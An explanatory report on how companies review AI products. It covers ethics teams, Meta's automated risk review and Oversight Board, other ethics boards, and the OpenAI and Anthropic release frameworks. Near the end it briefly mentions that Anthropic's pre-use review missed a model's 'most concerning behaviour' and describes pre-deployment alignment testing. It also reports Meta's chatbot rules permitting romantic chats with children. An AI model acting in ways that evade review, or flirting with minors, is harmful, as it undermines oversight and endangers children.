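Two later studies looked more closely at daily work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers at eight companies between February and July 2023. All were based in the United States.

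The interviewees were not a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, and people who know about the worst cases may have signed agreements not to. The studies therefore cannot establish how common a problem is. They also cannot show whether review prevented harm, because neither compared reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones.

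They also include little from people outside responsible AI. Ali and colleagues interviewed only a few, including a director at a large company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

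With those limits, the accounts agree on several points. First, product teams tended to consult reviewers late, after training a model and shortly before launch, when a major change would mean missing the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought in three months before a major launch with the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

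Reviewers who are brought in late tend to propose fixes that still fit the schedule. One interviewee had stopped spending much time on remedies such as collecting new data, because most product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end. Another said that a company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and that the list broke other systems.

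Ethics staff also had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely disrupts product work, but a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the feature. The product team kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Some reviewers could not measure problems properly either. One had to write custom programs to collect a product's outputs because the product team would not give access to a version that matched what customers used.

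Some interviewees resented this lack of authority, but several others thought product managers should make the final decision because they also have to consider cost and the benefit to users. This view is reasonable if the managers hear the evidence and are accountable for the result, but weaker if the reviewers never learn how the decision was made, as many interviewees reported.

Without authority, staff relied on persuasion. One of Ali's interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Others warned about lawsuits, which worked especially well. One said that a lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives by calling something a legal requirement. Interviewees also gained power during a scandal or an election, when the company feared bad publicity. But a fairness specialist told Ahlawat and colleagues that it was virtually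 impossible to start work if there was no legal risk and the fix would damage the product's results. It was also hard to win support for fixing harms to small groups, because managers wanted improvements that affected many users.

Persuasion depends on relationships, which companies kept breaking up. An intern in Ali's study had three bosses in three months. Relying on persuasion also puts individuals at risk. One interviewee said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Another started a company's AI ethics work but later left, fearing that they would discover a serious fault just before launch and have no protection when they reported it. Women and people from ethnic minorities often felt this pressure more, in part because their own experience of discrimination made it harder to stay silent.

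Most of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products. Microsoft's latest report suggests the company now has the formal procedure many interviewees lacked, although its reviewers may still depend on persuasion. Much of the newer evidence comes from companies and journalists, and some of the most detailed evidence is about Meta.

### Meta's automated risk review

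Human review takes a lot of time, and in 2025 Meta set out to automate much of it. The company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents.

Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve new kinds of risk or whose teams ask for help.

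Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further in June 2025, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He said that staff write rules in advance, for example about when a product must delete data, and that the system applies them and sends any issue they don't cover to a person.

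Automating routine checks is sensible because an expert who checks the same deletion rule again and again adds little and may get careless. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, but that people must check the systems.

Critics doubted that Meta would limit automation to routine questions. The documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

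Much of the disagreement is about who decides that a case is routine. A written rule works well for a known risk, such as keeping data too long. But if a new feature lets strangers find out where a teenager goes to school, and no question on the form covers this, the system won't alert an expert. The team could ask for a human review, but that might delay the launch.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, attributed the cuts to a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process, according to a memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts check for accuracy. This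 sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 documents described, but he gave no figures for how many reviews a person reads or how often the AI is wrong.

Audits can answer the second question when mistakes are common but are weaker when they are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and that one in every 1,000, or 27 in total, misses a serious risk. A random audit of 500 reviews would have about a 39% chance of including even one of those 27. Auditors would probably find more missed risks by focusing on products for children and on features unlike anything Meta has launched before.

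### Meta's chatbot rules: many approvals, one bad result

Human reviewers can also approve indefensible rules. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Horwitz, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

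Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. A US senator opened an investigation, and 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held responsible for harm to children. Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

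It is unclear how the passages got past so many people. Each department may have considered only its own question, with lawyers checking whether a rule was legal and engineers checking whether a model could follow it. In that case, nobody had to decide whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. But the chief ethicist's reported approval counts against this explanation, because that decision would seem to be part of an ethicist's job.

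Reviewers may also have relied on one another. Suppose a careful reviewer misses a serious fault 20% of the time. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each reads less carefully because two others will check, and misses the fault 60% of the time, all three will miss it in about 22% of cases, slightly more often than one careful reviewer would. Shared assumptions can have a similar effect, since three people who consider the same thing normal will all overlook it.

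Reviewers may also have felt pressure from above. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained to senior managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If reviewers knew that, they had a reason to let a doubtful passage through, and adding a fourth or fifth department to the review would not have removed that reason.

A mistake in the rules can also weaken later checks. A tester who saw a chatbot flirting with a 13-year-old could have checked the rules and marked the conversation acceptable. Rules that apply to thousands of later decisions therefore deserve closer review than a single product. At a minimum, the company should name one person accountable for the whole document and record who read each high-risk passage and what they objected to, rather than only list the departments that approved it.

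### Formal procedure and the box-ticking objection

The main argument for formal procedure is that it makes review less dependent on luck. Where review was voluntary, interviewees spent much of their time looking for product teams that would cooperate, and often ended up working with those that already cared about ethics. Compulsory review included every team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams that expected a review had to think about possible harms in advance. Some senior leaders read the documents closely and questioned data that looked cherry-picked. Required review should also be safer for staff, because a reviewer who follows the procedure stands out less than one who volunteers an objection.

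However, people may come to treat completing the form as the goal. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on Ari Waldman's research into privacy, in which companies produced extensive paperwork that did little to protect consumers. Waldman argued that regulators and judges can then start to accept the paperwork as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Ali's interviewees saw a similar habit among engineers, who asked whether their model needed to score 80% or 85% on a fairness test. A fixed number would make the form easy to complete, but the right score depends on what the model is for and whom it might harm.

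Ali's interviewees had mixed views on checklists. They said a checklist might not change a product directly, but it could alert an expert, who would then have a proper conversation with the team. Checklists are therefore a useful way to start a review but a poor substitute for one. Companies can design the rest of the procedure to make box-ticking harder.

| Problem | Possible design |
|---|---|
| The product team understates the risk on its form | Reviewers compare some forms with the product itself, choosing more from high-risk areas |
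| Review starts after the team has fixed the design | The first assessment comes before the team trains a model or promises a launch date |
| Reviewers find a fault but nobody has time to fix it | The review team has its own engineers and shares a formal goal with the product team |
| The product launches with a promise to fix faults later | Each promise has an owner and a deadline, and the next release waits until the fix is ready |
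| Several departments approve, and none feels responsible | One named person answers for the whole decision |

The third design comes from recommendations by Ahlawat and colleagues. The fourth addresses a compromise that several of their interviewees had made, spreading fixes over a series of releases. Each design has a drawback. Reviewers who assess products early spend time on some that the company later abandons, and engineers who work for the review team cannot build anything else.

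The company can also make test results binding for faults that a test can measure. The Microsoft team behind a web agent that answers customers' questions runs automated tests of the agent's accuracy and safety, and Microsoft reports that it halts deployment if the agent falls below the required standard. This removes the need to argue for a halt each time, but people still have to choose the standard.

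Ahlawat and colleagues also suggest tracking what happens after a warning, for example by counting how often a product update is approved despite exceeding a limit on bias. Suppose Wren tests 200 updates in a year, 20 exceed the limit and managers approve 18 of those. The review stopped only two of the 20 updates that failed, which a count of tests would not show. A low rate of overrides is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have real power or may have set the limit so loosely that almost nothing exceeds it.

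## AI ethics boards

Responsible AI teams judge one product at a time. Some companies use a standing ethics board for broader questions, such as whether to sell to the police at all or pursue research that others could misuse. Unlike a board of directors, an ethics board has no legal powers by default, so its influence depends on the powers the company grants it.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Suppose Wren, the company with the email assistant, wants to set one up.

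Wren must decide what the ethics board is for. The board could advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships and investors, interpret the company's published principles, examine individual releases, or check whether risk management works in practice. Strategic advice concerns the largest decisions, but the directors can ignore it. Interpreting the principles can affect many decisions if they are public and staff take them seriously. One of Google's AI principles was to "be socially beneficial", and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board might read this as ruling out the release of an easily misused model. A board that examines releases can object to a model before the company releases it. DeepMind's internal review committee, for example, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

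The legal structure determines whether the board is part of Wren or a separate organisation with a contract. This affects every other choice about the board, because employees and outsiders have access to different information and risk different losses.

Wren also needs rules for appointing and removing members. A board that chooses its own new members is harder to steer than one whose seats the chief executive fills. Members will speak more freely if the company can remove them only for misconduct. AI ethics boards have had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can take more cases and draw on more kinds of experience, but its members find it harder to agree. The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year, and each member received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. A board that meets twice a year can comment on general policy, but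 it would probably not meet in time to review a launch three weeks away, like Wren's.

An ethics board's rules for voting and calling meetings can decide the outcome of a review. If a board of nine needs six votes to object to a launch and three members are absent, all six present must agree. If only the chief executive can call a special meeting, the board might not meet before the launch.

Wren then has to decide whether the board's rulings bind the company. A contract can oblige Wren to follow them, but if Wren breaks it, a court would typically award compensation rather than reverse the company's decision. Rights attached to a special class of shares or written into the company's charter are usually easier to enforce, but few companies are likely to grant them because they would be giving up control.

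The board's resources include money, information and expert help. If Wren sets the budget each year, members know that a harsh opinion could lead to staff cuts in the next one. Paying several years in advance reduces this pressure. Information is harder to secure, because Wren can delay a document or bury the important part in a long one. A board with its own staff can check what managers tell it against internal audits and informal conversations with engineers.

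### Inside or outside the company

Members of an internal board know whom to ask, hear about troubled projects before anyone writes a report, and understand which managers' doubts to take seriously. But they are employees, and senior management can reassign them or close the board at any time. They rarely have legal powers, so they depend on good relations with the people they may need to oppose.

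External members can be blunt because they have careers elsewhere. An external board could also serve several companies and build up experience that no single company has. However, it sees only public information and what the company decides to share, and it takes longer than an internal board to learn how the company really works.

A company can close an external board as well as an internal one. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed most of its internal team working on the ethics of its algorithms. About five weeks later, in December, it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers. To survive a change of mind by the company's leaders, an external board needs money and appointments that the company cannot easily withdraw. Meta has gone further than most companies to provide them.

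### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018, and the board selected its first cases in October 2020. It mainly reviews decisions about users' posts, not how Meta builds AI models, but automated systems make many of those decisions.

Meta's money reaches the Oversight Board's members through a trust and a company. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) made the trust irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it pays in. The trust owns the company, Oversight Board LLC, which signs contracts with the members, pays them and employs their staff.

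Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta selects three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. The individual trustees also manage the LLC and, as its managers, appoint the Board's members. Meta and the Board's first co-chairs recruited the original members. Now a committee of members proposes candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the managers accept or reject each one within 30 days. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The managers can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a ruling.

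A standard case then goes through these steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A user who has already appealed to Meta and lost; Meta can also refer cases itself | 15 days after Meta's final decision |
| Selection | A committee of Board members, by majority vote | Up to 90 days |
| Decision | A panel of five, with at least one member from the region most affected; the full Board can order a fresh review | A target of 90 days |
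| Ruling on the post | Meta must carry it out unless this could break the law | 7 days |
| Wider recommendations | Meta must reply in public but may refuse | 60 days |

A user may therefore wait about six months for a result, by which time an election or a protest is often over. An expedited review takes at most 30 days. Meta can request one, but the co-chairs need Meta's consent to expedite a case themselves.

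The Oversight Board's ruling binds Meta only on the individual post under review. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The board can only recommend changes to the underlying rule, which could affect millions of posts.

The Board also depends on Meta for evidence. Meta must supply the post, its history and the reasons for its decision. Meta can decline requests for other information that it considers unnecessary, technically difficult to provide, legally privileged or too sensitive to share. In 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before the company removed them. Journalists had just revealed how large the system was.

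### Compliance, remit and money

Meta appears to carry out the binding rulings, but its record on recommendations depends on what counts as implementation. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives the highest figure, 80% of 326, and uses the loosest definition, which includes recommendations whose feasibility Meta has only agreed to explore. None of the three figures shows how many recommendations led Meta to change something it would otherwise have left alone.

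The evidence is better for a few individual changes. Meta used to remove posts containing an Iranian protest slogan that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". After Meta accepted the Board's view that protesters were using the slogan as political rhetoric, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board also found a 19.5% rise in widely viewed posts containing "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", after Meta relaxed its rule on the word. These before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes, such as a new wave of protests. To do better, the Board's staff would need Meta's internal data, which Meta does not always provide, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*.

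The Oversight Board's remit is narrow and excludes WhatsApp, Messenger, private Instagram messages, Marketplace listings and copyright decisions. Its bylaws define its subject as user-created content, so the rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children seem to fall outside it. The remit has grown a little, and in June 2026 the Board gave its first ruling on permanent account bans, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

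Meta can also make its largest changes without asking the Board. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme, loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. The new rules had been in force for three months when the Board responded in April. It criticised Meta for acting hastily and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The co-chairs can also speak out between cases, but their statements do not oblige Meta to act. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued one about Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings".

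The main weakness in the Board's independence is that Meta controls its future funding. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. The next month Meta agreed to extra funding that secures the Board's operations through 2028 (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*). The extra funding was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. This is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate, though it adds to money already in the trust. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, wrote that Meta had also renewed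 its commitment to refer difficult cases.

Meta cannot reclaim the money in the trust, so the trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but not from Meta gradually losing interest.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. The eight members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on transgender people and immigration. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council.

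The appointments caused the crisis, but the council also had little to do. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) points out that Google planned four meetings a year, expected members to work unpaid, and never made clear which projects they would examine or which executive would act on their advice. Two of the three authors are consultants at BCG, which advises companies on such matters, but these faults were already visible in 2019. Because the council had no record of cases, people judged it by its members. Google would have done better to define the work first and then let a committee with time and expertise choose people for it. That might still not have satisfied employees who objected to James, and a council without conservatives would have drawn complaints from others.

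Axon's board had a clearer job and successfully influenced a product decision. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some ethnic groups, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The board published its reasoning, so reversing the decision would have embarrassed the company.

Three years later Axon asked the board about a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it. Then, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools, along with constant camera surveillance. Axon had not consulted the board about this much broader plan. Members who learned of it shortly before the announcement pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of the eleven members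 resigned, and Axon paused the project.

The review failed because Axon decided what to bring to its board and when. The members had expertise, public standing and a record of changing the company's decisions, but they had no right to see a major plan before Axon announced it. A rule that certain products, such as new weapons, must wait for the board's opinion would have delayed the company by a few weeks and given Smith time to reconsider a decision he had made just after a massacre.

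Later in 2022, Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, according to Schuett and colleagues. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a use the original board had advised against. The technology had improved since then, so the original board might not have objected again, but it no longer existed to reconsider its advice in public.

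### DeepMind's attempts at independence within Google

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought outside oversight by making an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the names of the board's members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk soon helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Relying on outside experts is difficult in practice because the people who understand the technology best may be building it at other companies.

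DeepMind tried again on a smaller scale in 2016, when it started working with British hospitals. It appointed nine unpaid independent reviewers to examine its health division. They could question staff, commission their own audits and publish an annual report, and they used these powers to criticise the company. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division into a new unit, Google Health, and the panel ended. The reviewers had good access to information, but their mandate covered only one division, which the parent company could reorganise.

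In the most ambitious attempt, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like that of a non-profit organisation. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

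Bargaining power probably explains much of this. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted their company and competitors might have bought it. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind and paid for its computers and researchers. It had little reason to give up control, and could fairly argue against doing so because its shareholders were bearing the losses. Google DeepMind now has two internal councils, one for responsibility and safety in general and one for extreme risks from future systems. They are likely to be better informed than a panel of outsiders that meets a few times a year, but Google can change or close them.

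### Boards that have lasted: IBM and Microsoft

IBM's AI Ethics Board and Microsoft's Aether committee are internal bodies that have operated since the late 2010s. IBM's board consists of senior staff from across the company. Designated employees in each business unit screen projects and send the board the difficult ones. Aether, short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research", advises Microsoft's leaders. It has had working groups on subjects such as fairness and reliability, and regularly invites engineers to them. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI formally reviews products.

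Both bodies have features that Google's council lacked. Their members know the company, they have a steady supply of cases, and worried engineers have an established way to reach a senior executive. They may also have survived because they pose little threat to management, so their longevity doesn't show that they can stop important decisions.

Some evidence suggests that Aether has done more than that. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft executive who helped lead it, said the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had written limits into contracts, such as a ban on using its tools for face recognition. Whether a company will give up revenue on its ethics board's advice is a meaningful test of the board. But Horvitz did not name the customers or give amounts, so outsiders cannot check the claim or judge whether the sales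 mattered.

The evidence about IBM is mixed. In June 2020 the company told the US Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Three years later, journalists at *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates revealed that it had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance and that the contract was consistent with its promise. Outsiders cannot tell whether IBM's ethics board considered the contract, what it advised, or whether the company followed its advice.

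Neither company regularly publishes its board's recommendations and management's responses. Engineers may describe a problem more frankly if their comments stay confidential. A company could keep those comments private and still publish yearly totals of how many cases the board considered, how often it advised against a project, and how often managers went ahead anyway.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

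Stanford University gave ethical advice more force, without a veto over finished work, by withholding certain grants until researchers had completed a review. University boards already protect people who take part in experiments, but they generally do not consider how the results might harm society. Michael Bernstein and colleagues designed the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and described its first year in 2021.

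Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme at Stanford added a short statement to their proposals describing the main risks to society and how they would change the project to reduce them. The programme judged the proposals on scientific merit, then sent the promising ones to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. The panel could approve a proposal, comment on it or ask for a further response. The programme released the money only after this process was complete.

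The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further discussion with all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking small ones. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a failure to involve the people affected, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all who responded were willing to go through it again.

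These results are encouraging, particularly because researchers had the conversation before they hired staff or collected data. But the evidence comes from the review's creators and relies on what researchers said about their own projects. Some researchers may have held back criticism because the process controlled their funding. The study did not compare their projects with similar unreviewed ones, and it was too early to see whether the review prevented any harm.

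A company could copy the procedure by making computing time conditional on review. Wren's researchers need two months of computing time to retrain their model, and the company could grant it once they had answered the board's questions. This would give the board influence when changes are easiest to make.

Other parts of the Stanford model are harder to transfer. The university could draw on hundreds of academics with secure jobs and no stake in the proposals, but a company's reviewers usually work for the same executives as the applicants. Delays can also lose a company customers to a competitor, a risk Stanford does not face when it delays a grant. And a company can waive a rule it sets for its own computing budget. An exception for urgent projects would soon cover the most important ones, because executives consider those urgent.

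### Ethics washing

Critics suspect that many ethics boards are mainly ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics, or bodies such as ethics boards, to improve a company's reputation without letting them change its decisions. A company might appoint respected people, announce the board while facing criticism, and then send it only minor questions. Such a board can do more harm than having none, because customers and lawmakers may wrongly believe that someone is checking the company.

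Several of the boards described here fit part of the charge. Google announced a council without defining its influence on any decision. Facebook created the Oversight Board after scandals over privacy and the company's role in spreading hatred in Myanmar. Critics have accused the Board of avoiding controversial decisions and measuring its own success poorly. But the motive for creating a board doesn't determine what it will do. Despite the sceptical title of her article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Douek (2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms to how the company moderates content.

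Defenders of advisory boards reply that a board without a veto can still make a bad decision more expensive. In the earlier launch example, Wren went ahead because it would gain $10 million and bear only $5 million of the expected harm. If a public objection from an ethics board would cost Wren another $6 million in lost customers and departing staff, its expected cost would rise to $11 million, more than its gain, and it would wait. The figures are invented, but Axon's experience is broadly consistent with the argument. The company followed its board's public advice on face recognition, and it paused the drones amid resignations and a public outcry.

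A private objection adds almost nothing to Wren's costs unless it later appears in a lawsuit or the press. A board's approval can also make a harmful launch more attractive, for example if customers trust the board and its endorsement brings in another $2 million of sales. Members can carry out a threat to resign only once, and the company may then replace them with people who are easier to work with.

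Whether a board deters bad decisions therefore depends heavily on what it can publish. Candelon and colleagues recommend that a board be able to publish its recommendations and declare whether the company followed them. Meta comes close to this because it must answer each recommendation within 60 days, which makes its refusals visible even where it is free to refuse. But publicity also gives managers a reason to ask the board fewer difficult questions, so a board that can publish also needs the right to choose its own cases. Axon's board, for example, could publish its advice, but the company never asked for its advice on the school drones.

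## How frontier developers decide whether to release a model

An ethics board may not examine a particular model before its launch, so frontier developers have a separate release review to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Most describe this review in a frontier safety framework, a written policy that specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. At both companies, senior executives decide after hearing from safety staff.

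### OpenAI's two reports and one decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

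Each kind has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development.

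OpenAI's review of a new model begins with automated tests. To estimate what a determined attacker could do with the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

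If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

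The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. That person decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Altman or his delegate also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, for renewable one-year terms, and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The members therefore depend on the person they advise for their seats. Under the framework, leaders can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a launch by refusing to finish its work.

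If leaders overrule the group, OpenAI keeps a record of the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the framework doesn't require leaders to answer the group in writing, alert the board's committee or tell the public. Meta has to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations, so outsiders can count its refusals, which they can't do at OpenAI. An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that one person is clearly responsible for the decision, and a slow or divided group cannot delay an urgent one.

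OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI itself decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but it has to write down its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop being valid. Recording those conditions is useful because it gives staff a reason to reopen a decision after release.

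### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic bases its review on a periodic report about its models, with extra analyses when a new model is much more capable. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's publicly available models and some of those it uses only internally.

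Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The company also usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders, and is experimenting with more formal outside review. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Including the criticism matters because directors who see only the final report may not learn what staff disagreed about.

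The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves relevant development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees whether the work has enough resources, and rules on what the policy means. The position is stronger than that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because the officer shares the right to decide. But the policy gives the officer no fixed term and has no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. As a founder, he is hard to ignore or dismiss, but he also has a large financial stake in the company's success.

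Anthropic's policy is weakest on internal use, because it does not require approval beforehand and relies mostly on later review. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic did hold a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but that review was separate from the policy and missed the most concerning behaviour.

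OpenAI has announced a firmer rule. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the company's safeguards. This means staff have to test whether the model behaves as intended before colleagues can start using it. The rule addresses the timing problem, but its value depends on whether the tests can reveal behaviour that appears only after weeks of real work.

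### Decisions based on marginal risk

A developer may argue that it should be able to release a dangerous model because similar models are already available. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and a terrorist needs only one of them. With all five available, the chance of an attack is 2% a year, and withdrawing any one model would reduce it to 1.9%. Each company can correctly say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. But if all five withdrew their models, the risk would fall by two percentage points.

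When this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the usual two approvals. If the risk across the industry is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

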